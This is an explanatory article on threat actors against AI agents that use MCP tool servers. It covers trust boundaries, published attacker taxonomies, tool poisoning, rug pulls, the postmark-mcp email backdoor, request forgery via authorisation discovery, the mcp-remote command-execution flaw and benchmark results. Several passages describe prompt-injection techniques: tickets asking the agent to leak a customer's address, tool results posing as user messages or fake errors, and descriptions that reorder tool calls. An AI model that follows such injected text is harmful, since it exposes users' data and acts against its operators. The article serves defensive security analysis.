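# Threat actors against AI agents that use external tools

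## How an AI agent uses external tools and whom it has to trust

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, calling a tool and reading the result before it chooses again. Tools let the model do things it cannot do by generating text alone, such as looking up an order or sending an email. Often one party develops the agent, another writes the tools and a third runs them. Each of them can influence the agent's behaviour, and so can anyone who writes a document that the agent later reads. Any of these people who have hostile intent are threat actors, whom security engineers describe by their access, knowledge, capabilities and objectives.

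The common standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in November 2024. Anthropic later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. A standard reduces the number of connectors needed. In an example from KodeKloud's *What Is MCP and Why It Matters for AI Tooling*, five AI applications that each need the same five tools would require twenty-five separate connectors without a shared protocol and ten with one.

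Adoption has been quick. On 28 July 2026, the day the current version of the specification came out, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, the libraries programmers use to build both ends of a connection. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a lower figure of over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Anthropic also lists more than 950 tool servers in its own directory, which millions of people use daily. KodeKloud, a training company, puts the official registry at close to ten thousand servers by May 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the protocol, because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but these accounts mention no rival standard.

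### Host, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application. It creates a client within itself for each connection, and each client connects to exactly one server, the program that offers tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host also manages permissions, obtains the user's consent and keeps the full conversation.

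A hypothetical but ordinary online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. Customers talk to the agent through a chat window on the shop's website. The host runs on the shop's own machine and has four clients, each connected to a different server. The ticket server, which the shop runs on its internal network, fetches support requests. Anyone can submit a request by writing to the shop's public address. The customer-database server looks up names, addresses and orders. The shop's developers installed it as an open-source package on the same machine as the host. The shop also runs the email server, which sends messages in the shop's name. An outside company runs the translation server for this shop and many other businesses.

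### One tool call from start to finish

Before any customer turns up, the client for the ticket server sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a list of its tools, in which one entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_ticket",
  "description": "Fetch a support ticket and its messages. Use when a customer asks about an earlier complaint.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
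    "properties": {
      "ticket_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Ticket number, such as T-20417"
      }
    },
    "required": ["ticket_id"]
  }
}
```

The tool description consists of the text and the input schema. Software can check the part of the schema that specifies which arguments the tool accepts. The rest of the description, including the sentence inside the schema, is ordinary English written by whoever runs the server.

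The host collects such lists from all four servers and merges them into one registry for the model. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* illustrates this step with a few lines of code. In practice, the tool descriptions go into the model's context, the text from which it produces its next words. A host with hundreds of tools may load only some of them at a time.

A customer asks what became of complaint T-20417, and the model picks `get_ticket` and fills in the number. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, calls this design "model-controlled": the model can find and invoke tools based on the conversation alone. So far the model has only produced text that names a tool and its arguments, and the host still has to carry out the request or refuse it. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny the call.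 Here the human in the chat is the customer, who may gain from an improper lookup, so approval protects the shop only if it comes from the shop's staff.

If nobody objects, the client sends a `tools/call` request, and the ticket server looks up the record and returns it. The result here is text, the complaint exactly as the customer typed it, but results can also include images, audio or structured data. The host adds the result to the context, and the model reads it and continues, perhaps with a call to the translation server and then one to the email server. The host also adds error messages to the context, since a model can often correct a faulty call after reading them.

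Text from the server enters the model's context both before the call, as a tool description, and after it, as a result. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs but only recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, so the required step is left to the party a cautious client has most reason to distrust.

### What the July 2026 specification changed

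The call above follows the specification of 28 July 2026. Under the previous version, dated 25 November 2025, a client began with an `initialize` handshake that settled the protocol version and the features each side supported. A server on the web could then issue a session identifier to link later requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records the removal of both. Every request now carries its protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it without information from earlier requests. A client can optionally send a `server/discover` request to learn in advance what a server supports.

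Servers can also no longer initiate requests. When a server needs something during a call, such as a confirmation from the user, it returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Two months earlier, the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) had criticised the protocol for reversing the usual pattern in which clients query servers. The change restores that pattern, although a server can still put a question to the user in its reply.

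A server that must keep track of something between calls, such as a half-finished return of goods, now issues an identifier called a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The handle is therefore in the model's context, unlike the old session identifier, which travelled in an HTTP header. The Model Context Protocol team describes this as an improvement in the release announcement, because the model can carry a handle from one tool to another. But someone who can steer the model might also get it to repeat the handle elsewhere, so the protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers that use authorisation from accepting a handle as proof of identity.

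Much of the research on MCP security, including the NSA's guidance, concerns older versions of the protocol. Findings about session identifiers do not carry over directly to the revised version, but they still matter for older software. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), clients that support both generations fall back to the handshake when they connect to an old server. Findings about descriptions and results carry over better, because servers still supply both as free text.

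### Local servers, remote servers and their tokens

A local server is a program on the same machine as the host. The client starts it as a subprocess, and the two exchange messages over the program's standard input and output, so their traffic does not cross a network. Unless somebody confines the server to a sandbox, it runs with the same privileges as the client, according to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance. The shop's database server could therefore, in principle, read every file that the host can read.

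A remote server runs elsewhere and takes requests over the web. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client sends each message as a separate HTTP request to a single address. The translation company's code never runs on the shop's machine, which limits the damage it can do there. But the shop cannot inspect that code, and the company can change it at any time. The security consultant Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that a change to a local package has to wait until the user installs an update, though few users check what the update altered.

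The two arrangements also keep credentials in different places. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a local server should take its credentials from its environment, which usually means settings that the operating system passes to the program when it starts. The open-source package can therefore read the password to the shop's customer database. For a remote server, the client obtains an access token, a credential that lets whoever holds it call a service, and attaches it to every request. Each token should work at only one server. These rules apply only if the deployment uses authorisation, which the specification makes optional. Servers may also hold credentials for other services they use. The shop's email server, for example, has a key to the service of the company that delivers its mail.

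The model needs none of these secrets, because it names a tool and the client or the server supplies the credential. This keeps credentials out of the context, but it also means that an attacker who can influence which tool the model names doesn't need to steal one.

### Why text from a tool can work as a command

By the time the model answers the customer, its context holds the shop's instructions, the customer's question, the tool descriptions from four servers and the text of a ticket. The model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. With a database, a programmer can send the query and the user's input separately, and the database will never execute the input, but language models have no such second channel. Developers label which passages come from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to rank those sources. The training makes a model less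 likely to follow a stray instruction but doesn't rule it out.

A developer also couldn't simply train the model to ignore every instruction in tool text, because the model has to follow some of them to do its job. These include the line "Use when a customer asks..." in the description of `get_ticket`, or an error message that asks for a date in another format. In *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) attribute much of the danger to this dependence on free text, because anyone who can alter any text the model reads can influence the agent without touching its code. They wrote in March 2026, before the revision, but their point does not depend on handshakes or sessions.

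In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, someone might end a complaint to a shop with a request that the shop's assistant look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. The attack is called indirect because the attacker can leave text where the agent will read it instead of communicating with the agent directly.

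Such an attack turns the agent into a confused deputy, the security term for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The person who wrote the ticket has no access to the customer database, but the agent does. When the agent makes the lookup, every technical check succeeds because the credential is genuine and the request is well formed, and none of the checks covers whose instructions prompted the call.

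Confused deputies do not require a language model. Until June 2026 a server from commercetools (2026), a maker of software for online shops, fell back on its own stored token in remote mode whenever a request arrived without one, so a caller with no credentials could borrow the server's. The company's new major version rejects such requests. Schneider sees a more general weakness, since MCP does not inherently pass the user's identity to the server, which then cannot tell who started a call. That goes too far for servers that demand a separate token from each user, because the token can identify its owner. It holds for the shop's database server, which uses one password for every customer in the chat window. (The official security guidance reserves "confused deputy" mainly for a narrower case, in which a server that relays logins to another service lets an attacker skip the user's consent.)

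### The shop's trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a line across which data or commands pass between parties that do not fully trust each other. The shop has more of them than it has servers:

| Where the boundary runs | The shop's side | The other party | What crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Host | Customers | Questions and answers |
| Connection to the model | Host | The company that runs the language model | The context goes out; tool choices and replies come back |
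| Contents of the ticket server | Host and ticket server | Anyone who writes to the support address | Text of tickets |
| Installation of the database server | Host machine and customer records | Authors of the package and of the code it depends on | Program code and its updates |
| Outgoing mail | Email server | The delivery company and every recipient | Messages in the shop's name |
| Connection to the translation server | Host | The translation company, which also serves other businesses | Customers' text goes out; tool descriptions and translations come back |
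| Network path to outside services | Host and email server | Whoever controls equipment along the way | Requests, replies and access tokens |

The ticket server is the easiest of these to misjudge. The shop owns both ends of the connection, so a diagram of the machines would show no boundary there, but strangers write most of what comes through it. The NSA recommends treating each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even when the tool has passed a review.

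MCP addresses mutual distrust among servers through a design principle that no server should read the whole conversation or see into another server, and the host enforces this separation. The translation company therefore receives only the passages that the agent sends for translation and has no connection to the customer database. But the separation applies only to messages between programs. Inside the model's context, the translation company's tool description sits beside customer records and the tool that sends email, and text from one server can affect what the model does with another. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations, users routinely combine servers in this way, so the risk depends on the whole session. The shop could vet each of its four servers separately, find nothing wrong, and still have an agent that reads a stranger's ticket, looks up a customer's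 address and emails it out.

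## How published taxonomies describe and divide the attackers

Any threat actor has four attributes: access, knowledge, capabilities and an objective. The stranger who writes such a ticket needs only the shop's public address for access, a guess that an AI agent reads the mail for knowledge, and persuasive English for capabilities. Their objective is to get another customer's address. An employee of the translation company might have the same objective, but that employee can rewrite a tool description and read every passage the agent sends for translation, so the shop would need different defenses.

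An attacker's knowledge includes what they can see of the agent's behaviour as well as what they know about how it was built. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who plants a document in a database and can see how often users retrieve it. The attacker can then keep rewriting the document until it comes up more often.

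Li's team did not have that advantage in their own experiments, because the web agents they attacked were closed commercial products. They invented a refrigerator, advertised it on Reddit and linked the posts to a website with a form for credit card details. Agents that reached the site through Reddit gave away card numbers and addresses in all ten trials. When the researchers gave agents the site's link directly, the attack failed all ten times. Agents have changed a lot since early 2025, so these rates can't be used to estimate current ones. But the website was the same in both conditions, and the difference came from the attackers' access to Reddit, a platform that the agents trusted.

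Only a person or an organisation can have all four attributes. An attack technique is something an actor does, such as indirect prompt injection. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the technique work. At the shop, for instance, the host may send out a customer's address without checking who asked for it. The attack surface is every place where hostile input can get in, from the support address to the database package's updates.

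Writers on MCP often fail to distinguish dishonest maintainers from attackers who hijack honest ones, partly because the same technique name can cover both. In a rug pull, a tool's description or behaviour changes after the user has approved it. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the server's own maintainer in *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Landscape, Security Threats, and Future Research Directions*. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security*, describes rug pulls as attacks on dependencies and update channels, so the maintainer may also be a victim. A user would notice the same change in both cases, but the response should differ. A business using the tool should drop a dishonest maintainer, whereas an honest maintainer whose account has been hijacked is the person best placed to help.

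### Five divisions of the attackers

Li and colleagues divide attackers into malicious users, who talk to the agent directly, and external attackers, who manipulate what it reads or the services it depends on. Most earlier research dealt only with users, because few other people can interfere in a conversation with a plain chatbot. The division captures what is new about agents, but the external group is very broad. It includes both a person who posts on Reddit to manipulate agents and a company that secretly changes the output of a service it runs, even though only the company sees the requests sent to that service.

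Hou and colleagues divide attackers into malicious developers, external attackers and malicious users, and add a fourth heading, "security flaws". (These headings appear in the October 2025 revision but not in the first version, from March 2025, which is still online, so citations should specify the version.) They assign sixteen risks to the four headings and record whether each arises when someone creates, deploys, operates or maintains a server. Seven of the risks fall under malicious developers, including rug pulls and tool poisoning, which means placing hostile instructions in a tool's description or schema. They built a demonstration of each risk in an isolated environment to show that the attacks were possible, but did not measure how often attacks succeed.

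The headings don't always match the attackers in the demonstrations. Under malicious users, Hou's team listed the theft of keys, which local servers keep in plain text in configuration files. The machine's owner already has those keys, so the thief must be someone else who has got into the machine. Their example of unauthorised access, also under malicious users, is an attacker who obtains a leaked session identifier and sends commands directly to the server, bypassing the agent. Only older versions of the protocol have such identifiers. The external attackers category contains only two risks, spreading a doctored installer and posting text for an agent to read. The installer runs code on the victim's machine, which posted text cannot do by itself.

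In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) distinguish content-injection adversaries from supply-chain adversaries. Content-injection adversaries can create or edit material that the agent processes, such as support tickets, emails and calendar events, but cannot talk to the agent or change its configuration. Supply-chain adversaries control or compromise the servers that users install, and can run code on the users' machines. Knowing what an attacker cannot do helps a defender rule out irrelevant safeguards. For example, checking a software package's signature does not stop an attacker who plants instructions in a support ticket.

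The supply-chain class is less satisfactory. It merges a company that runs a malicious server with an intruder who tampers with a legitimate one, and only local servers give an attacker the power to run code on the user's machine. Errico and colleagues' third adversary is the agent itself, when it causes harm during an ordinary task without hostile intent. They have no class for malicious users.

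Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, distinguish five classes for agents in general, whether or not they use MCP:

- An unprivileged external attacker sends the agent prompts or links, as any user could.
- A malicious content provider controls a web page, a document or a service's reply that the agent may read.
- A supply-chain attacker tampers with packages, plugins, models or databases on which the agent depends.
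- An insider or developer has direct access to the configuration, the prompts or the secrets.
- Someone who has taken over an outside service, such as the agent's email account, exploits the agent's trust in it.

The papers sometimes use the same term differently. Li's team defines an external attacker as someone who stays out of the conversation with the agent, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for someone who joins it. They also say that they mostly consider unintentional vulnerabilities, so their insider class includes employees who misconfigure the agent as well as those who sabotage it.

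Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, list malicious developers, supply-chain attackers and insiders, as well as state-sponsored and organised groups. They acknowledge that the papers they survey document chains of exploits rather than campaigns by particular states. A state agency has more money and patience than a lone criminal, but it still needs a point of entry, perhaps a server it runs or text it plants, so its resources are better treated as part of its capabilities than as grounds for a separate class.

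None of these five divisions has a separate class for an attacker on the network path between the host and a server, or for a connected server that attacks through another. Some other MCP research is narrower. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) covers only malicious servers and arranges twelve categories of attack by the server component that carries them. *MCPXKIT* (2025) presents a toolkit with 31 types of attack in four categories, but leaves malicious users to future work.

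### Why a flaw is not an attacker

Hou and colleagues use "security flaws" to mean old server versions with known vulnerabilities that users reinstall, credentials that still work after an update should have cancelled them, and configurations that drift away from their secure settings. None of these has an objective, and usually somebody has to find the flaw before it does any harm. Leftover credentials, for example, can benefit "previously authorized users or malicious actors".

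A former employee of the shop whose old key still works already knows how the customer database is organised and may need only a single login. A stranger would first have to find the key and then work out what it opens. Cancelling the key fixes the flaw in either case, but an investigator trying to learn what was taken, or a manager deciding how urgent the matter is, needs to consider who the attacker is.

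The heading is still useful, because flaws can do damage when no attacker is present. In May 2025, a fault in how the work-management software company Asana separated its customers let data pass between organisations. Up to 1,000 enterprises were affected, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. A list of attackers alone would leave this incident out. Gaire and colleagues cover such cases by separating security, which concerns unauthorised access and changes, from safety, which concerns unintended harm, and they note that a failure of one kind often leads to the other. This division seems better than a fourth type of attacker, because it includes accidents without attributing them to anyone.

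A later paper, *MCP-38* by Shen and colleagues, traces its entry on poor isolation between customers to Hou's "security-flaw attacker category". Poor isolation is a vulnerability, and other customers on the same server are best placed to exploit it.

### Lists of threats

*MCP-38* lists threats, meaning ways something can go wrong, and does not sort them by who is responsible. Shen and colleagues started from the specification and divided it into four surfaces: the user's dealings with the agent, the client, the protocol's messages and the server. For each surface, they asked what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They then compared the candidate threats with earlier research and with general catalogues, including two from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. They merged candidates that had the same root cause and surface, and kept separate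 those that worked differently or needed different remedies.

Next they discarded every candidate threat for which they found no evidence. A vulnerability record, a published security advisory, a researcher's proof of concept or an observation in a server registry counted as evidence, and 38 threats remained. This filter should exclude purely theoretical attacks, but it is hard to check. The summary table gives only an OWASP list as the source for the interception of network traffic and for approval fatigue, in which users face so many requests for permission that they stop reading them. The filter also favours older features, because an attack on a feature new in the July 2026 specification could not have left evidence by March.

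Shen's team grouped the 38 threats by the kind of remedy they call for:

| Category in *MCP-38* | Main remedy |
|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation and poisoning | Check and clean tool names, descriptions and schemas |
| Prompt injection and boundary breaking | Isolate retrieved content from instructions in the host |
| Identity, trust and supply chain | Sign software and descriptions, authenticate both ends, write secure server code |
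| Access control and logic drift | Enforce limits on the agent's actions while it runs |
| Data exfiltration and resource abuse | Monitor where data goes and set quotas |

One dishonest server operator falls into several categories. A poisoned description belongs under semantic manipulation because a host can inspect the text, while a rug pull belongs under identity and trust because the host needs a signature or similar proof that the tool is still the one the user approved.

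The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, approved its paper in January 2026 and based it on the specifications of June and November 2025. The paper names its twelve categories after failed or missing controls, such as access control, input validation and logging. The coalition also ranks individual threats by how closely they depend on MCP. It considers seven specific to the protocol, including tool poisoning. Another eight are known threats that take a different form or get worse in MCP systems, such as prompt injection and network interception. The remaining nineteen are conventional, including stolen credentials and tools that read files outside their permitted folder.

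More than half of the coalition's 34 threats would therefore be familiar to a security team that had never heard of MCP, and the team could reuse many of its existing controls. The line between conventional and MCP-specific threats is a matter of judgement, however. The coalition counts rug pulls as conventional because other software can also receive hostile updates, while Shen and colleagues attribute them to the protocol's lack of a built-in way to verify that a tool hasn't changed.

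A threat list works well as a checklist for testers, and it lets two organisations use the same number for the same attack. But the shop can't tell from the list alone which entries apply to it. Interception appears in both catalogues, and it is a concern for the connection to the translation company but not for the database server, which exchanges messages with the host inside one machine. To see this, the shop has to ask who could intercept what, which is a question about actors. A list of actors is too coarse for testing, though, because a tester can't work out what to try from an entry like "malicious server operator".

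### What attackers want

Seven objectives cover most attacks on agents that use tools:

| Objective | Meaning | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | Moving data out to a place the attacker can read | The agent emails a customer's address to a stranger |
| Credential theft | Obtaining a password, key or access token | The database package copies the password it receives at startup |
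| Manipulation | Making the agent give wrong answers or act against the wishes of its owner or user | A planted ticket leads the agent to misstate the refund policy |
| Privilege escalation | Gaining the ability to do something the attacker was not authorised to do | A customer in the chat gets the agent to open someone else's order |
| Resource abuse | Using up computing time, quotas or money | A customer sends the agent into a long series of paid translations |
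| Fraud | Deceiving people or systems for financial gain | The agent sends false invoices in the shop's name |
| Persistence | Keeping access or influence after the first attack is over | Hostile text in the agent's long-term memory affects later conversations |

The definitions mostly follow the seven goals of Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who count a stolen key as exfiltrated data. There is good reason to separate stolen credentials from other data, because a database password may let the thief come back without using the agent, while a customer's address rarely helps anyone attack the shop again. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list supply-chain compromise as a goal, but the term better describes how an attacker gets in, since people seldom tamper with a package for its own sake.

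They also distinguish enablers, which give an attacker more leverage, from outcomes, which are the damage itself. Privilege escalation and persistence are enablers, while exfiltration, resource abuse and fraud are outcomes. Credential theft is usually an enabler too, although a thief may just sell the credentials. Manipulation can be either. If a hostile ticket makes the agent give a customer a wrong answer, the manipulation is itself an outcome. If it makes the agent look up an address that the ticket's author has no right to see, the manipulation has led to privilege escalation, and exfiltration follows only when the address reaches the author.

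The distinction helps readers interpret experiments. A researcher who gets a model to call a forbidden tool has demonstrated an enabler. The resulting harm would depend on what the tool can reach and whether the attacker can see or use the result, and the success rate of the call alone measures neither.

### Six actors, sorted by access

The people in these taxonomies fall into six groups when divided by access. Outsiders who plant content form their own group because they neither run any part of the system nor talk to the agent. A cross-server attacker has the same access as a malicious server operator but does the damage through a different server's tools, so the shop could limit what each server can do and still miss the attack. Insiders have no separate group because their access depends on their job. An employee who maintains the ticket server has the same access as its operator, while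 a clerk who only chats with the agent has the same access as a user.

The limits below apply to an attacker who holds one position and has no other vulnerability to exploit. Many real attackers will try to combine several positions.

| Actor | Access | What the actor cannot do from this position alone |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious server operator | Writes one server's tool descriptions and results, and reads the arguments sent to it; a local server also runs code on the host's machine | Read the whole conversation through the protocol; run code on the host's machine from a remote server |
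| Malicious user or other tenant | A user sends the agent messages and reads its replies; a tenant, meaning another customer of a shared server, sends requests to that server | Change the server's code or tool descriptions; use tools that the host or server does not offer them |
| Outsider who plants content | Writes a ticket, web page or document that the agent may read | Talk to the agent directly, change its configuration or decide when it reads the text |
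| Network attacker | Controls equipment between the host and a remote service, and can intercept or block traffic | Read or alter properly encrypted messages; reach a local server that uses standard input and output |
| Supply-chain compromiser | Alters a package, dependency, installer or update before the victim installs it | Affect a machine that never installs or runs the altered software |
| Cross-server attacker | Supplies text from one connected server that influences how the model uses another | Call the other server directly or use its credentials without going through the agent |

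## Malicious server operators

A malicious server operator is a person or company that writes or runs a server the user has chosen to connect. The operator must first persuade someone to choose the server, and a convincing name and description may be enough. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues report that there were more than 16,000 public MCP servers by August 2025, and they found no robust auditing at the sites that listed them. Shen and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a registry that accepts entries without a login and adds a server named after GitHub, the code-hosting service. Developers who search for a GitHub integration then see the impostor beside the genuine servers. The name can also mislead the model. Zhao's team gives the example of a host with two PayPal servers, where only the impostor has the word "official" in its name.

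At the online shop, either the authors of the local database package or the company behind the remote translation server could be dishonest, but their powers would differ at almost every stage:

| Stage | Operator of a local server | Operator of a remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Installation and startup | Runs code on the user's machine, normally with the client's privileges | Runs code only on the operator's own machines |
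| Tool listing | Writes names, descriptions and schemas, and changes them through updates | Writes the same text, can change it at any moment and can show different customers different versions |
| Tool call | Reads the arguments, and can also read files on the machine | Reads the arguments and the access token for this server |
| Result | Writes whatever the model reads next | The same |
| Authorisation | Usually finds credentials in the environment | Tells the client which addresses to fetch or open |

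A local server's code can run before the model does anything. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in an open database of malicious packages, describes a package on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, that posed as the official server for the Postgres database. During installation, it sent the computer's name, the current folder and a few version details to an outside address. The address contained the words "canary log", so this may have been a researcher's experiment, but a thief could have copied passwords at the same point.

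Users often copy the settings that launch a server from its documentation, which the operator also writes. Zhao and colleagues describe settings in which the line that starts the server inside a container, an apparent precaution, also gives the container access to the machine's entire disk. Most hosts then launch the server every time they start, without asking the user again.

The translation company has none of these powers. It receives an access token with each request, but a properly issued token works only at the company's own server, so it gives the company no additional access.

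### Tool poisoning

A poisoned tool description reaches the client before the user has asked for anything. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The client receives tool descriptions that contain hostile instructions and stores them unchecked. When the user later makes an ordinary request, the model reads it together with the poisoned text. The model may then call a tool with arguments the attacker wanted, and the client carries out the call.

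Zhao and colleagues describe four attacks open to a malicious server operator. The operator can exaggerate a tool's merits in its description so that the model prefers it to a better one. They can also imitate another server's tool to receive requests meant for it. A description can change the order of the model's work, for example by stating that a "security check" must follow every other tool and receive its output. Finally, a tool can request more information than it needs. In the paper's example, a restaurant-booking tool requests the user's health details, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions.

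Requesting more data than the tool needs is the hardest of the four to filter out, because it requires no suspicious command. The translation company could add a required field for the customer's email address to its schema. The model already has the address in its context and must fill in every required field to make a valid call. A filter that removed the field would protect the customer, but the server could then reject the call as incomplete.

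### Rug pulls

Reading every description before approving a server does not protect a user against later changes. The client receives a remote operator's edits the next time it requests the list of tools. Updates to a local server can arrive almost as quickly because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, launch settings can make the host fetch the latest version of a package at every start. A user who has inspected the source code may therefore run different code the next time the server starts.

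Automated checks can also miss changes made after a tool is registered. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on MCP systems, used a scanner that examined each tool's schema at registration but did not check again if the schema or the server's behaviour changed.

An operator can also carry out a rug pull by changing only a tool's code and leaving its description the same. In September 2025, the operator of the npm package postmark-mcp used this method to target its users' email.

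### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark, which delivers email for other companies' software, had published the code of an MCP server on GitHub but had not released the server on npm. A developer copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The package let an AI agent send email through Postmark, and its first fifteen versions did only that.

Version 1.0.16 of the server added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Koi, a security company that sells protection against such packages, lists password resets, invoices and internal memos among the kinds of message at risk. The agent could not detect the change, because it called the same tool with the same arguments and received accurate confirmation that the email had been sent. A person approving each message would not have noticed either, because the extra recipient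 appeared only in the server's code.

Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed, and the company's researchers then found the line of code. The developer did not reply when they wrote, but the package disappeared from npm. Postmark said it was not involved with the package and advised users to remove it, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. Copies that people had already installed could keep forwarding mail after the package was removed from npm.

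Accounts differ on how long the package was legitimate and how long it leaked emails. Koi wrote that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious, and described emails leaking for months. But according to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. OSV's entry for the package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September. By these dates, the package was legitimate for about two days, and the backdoor had been public for about nine days when OSV listed it.

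The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, at about 300 organisations that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The company called this a guess. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and some were probably automated copies that never sent any email.

The case is usually described as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The attack needed only a package that people had trusted with their email, which is the same access the shop's email server has. It did not require prompt injection or a flaw in the protocol.

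### Hostile results

A server that behaves well until the model calls it can still attack through its answer, most simply by lying. The translation company could soften a customer's complaint or turn a question about refunds into a demand for one. A filter that looks for instructions would miss this because the text would contain none. Zhao and colleagues add that a false claim may be more persuasive when the user hears it from a trusted assistant.

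A malicious server can also put commands in the results its tools return. In one example, a flight-booking tool reserves the right ticket and then tells the agent to book a particular hotel. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to make such commands convincing. A result can be disguised as a message from the user saying that the old task is finished and a more urgent one has come up. It can report a false error and explain what the agent must do to get the real answer. Or it can claim that the tool has been replaced and direct the agent to another tool, which carries out the attack.

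Birhan and colleagues note that a host can keep hostile text away from the model by scanning results before the model reads them, but that this scan cannot undo anything the server did during the call.

The operator can also address the user directly, because MCP lets a server request more information during a call. Zhao's team gives the hypothetical example of a restaurant tool that offers a free meal to anyone who enters their government ID number. This is still possible under the July 2026 specification.

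### Internal addresses in authorisation discovery

A client that needs a token for a remote server uses information from that server to find where to get one. The server rejects the first request and gives the address of a document about its authorisation. That document names one or more authorisation servers. The client then fetches the authorisation server's description, which lists the addresses for logging in and obtaining a token. A malicious operator can insert an address of its choice at each of these steps.

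Suppose the translation company's server gives the shop's client an address on the shop's internal network. The company cannot reach that network from outside, but the client can, and it will send the request on the company's behalf. This is called server-side request forgery. Model Context Protocol's security guidance, updated for the July 2026 version, lists several possible targets. The most valuable may be the internal address where cloud providers let a machine look up its own credentials. The guidance also lists databases and administration pages that trust any request from the same machine.

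The reply to the request goes to the client, so the operator sees only what the client passes on, for instance in an error message or a later step of the login. But a request that changes something on the internal service can do damage even if the operator never sees the reply.

The guidance requires clients that run on servers to consider this risk, but it only recommends defences, such as refusing private network addresses and checking every redirect. A strict ban on private addresses might block legitimate logins, which is a practical reason for the softer wording. The shop's own ticket server, for example, has a private address. Checking an address once is not enough, because the attacker can point a domain name to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later.

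### When connecting was enough: CVE-2025-6514

The main limit on remote operators is that their code stays on their own machines, but a flaw in mcp-remote, a popular program, removed that limit. Many early hosts could only use local servers, so their users installed mcp-remote, which ran locally and relayed messages to a server on the web. According to JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), a malicious server could use the login procedure to run commands on the user's computer.

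The attack began when the user added the server's address to the host's settings and restarted the host. The server responded that it required a login. The relay program, mcp-remote, then requested the login page's address, and the server returned one that contained a command. To open the address in a browser on Windows, mcp-remote passed it through PowerShell, a program that executes commands, and PowerShell ran the embedded command. The attack did not involve the model or require the user to log in or ask the agent anything.

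On Windows, JFrog's researchers gained full control over the command. On macOS and Linux, they could start programs but had limited control over what those programs did. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16.

JFrog called this the first full takeover of a client's machine by an untrusted remote server in a realistic setting, but it was a demonstration by researchers. In the GCVE (2025) vulnerability record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation. CISA made that assessment on 9 July 2025, the day the record came out, so it is little evidence of whether attackers exploited the vulnerability later.

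To prevent this kind of flaw, the current MCP guidance requires clients to accept only ordinary web addresses for logins and forbids them from opening those addresses with a command shell. Because these rules apply to client developers, they do not protect a user who still has an old copy of mcp-remote.

### Experiments on hosts and models

*When MCP Servers Attack*, published in September 2025, tested twelve malicious servers. The researchers built one for each category of attack and installed them locally. The hosts were Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and a simple host built with the open-source framework fast-agent. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each attack fifteen times per combination of host and model, starting a new conversation each time.

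Six of the attacks succeeded in every run. Five of these relied on launch settings or on code inside the server, so the model could not refuse them. Their success mainly shows that the hosts did not restrict the servers. The sixth used hostile results, which the models passed on to the user.

Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 89.3% of runs on average, but the rate varied greatly by host. With GPT-4o, the attack always worked on fast-agent and never on Cursor. Using Cursor's system prompt (the instructions a host gives its model) in fast-agent cut the success rate from 100% to 6.7%.

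Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test in October 2025, with ten models and 2,000 attack instances. They altered copies of 304 working tools to produce 405 malicious ones. The agents had 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding a national park with hiking trails, while the malicious tools were designed to make them do something else. The researchers judged most attacks by their effects, for example by checking whether a file had changed.

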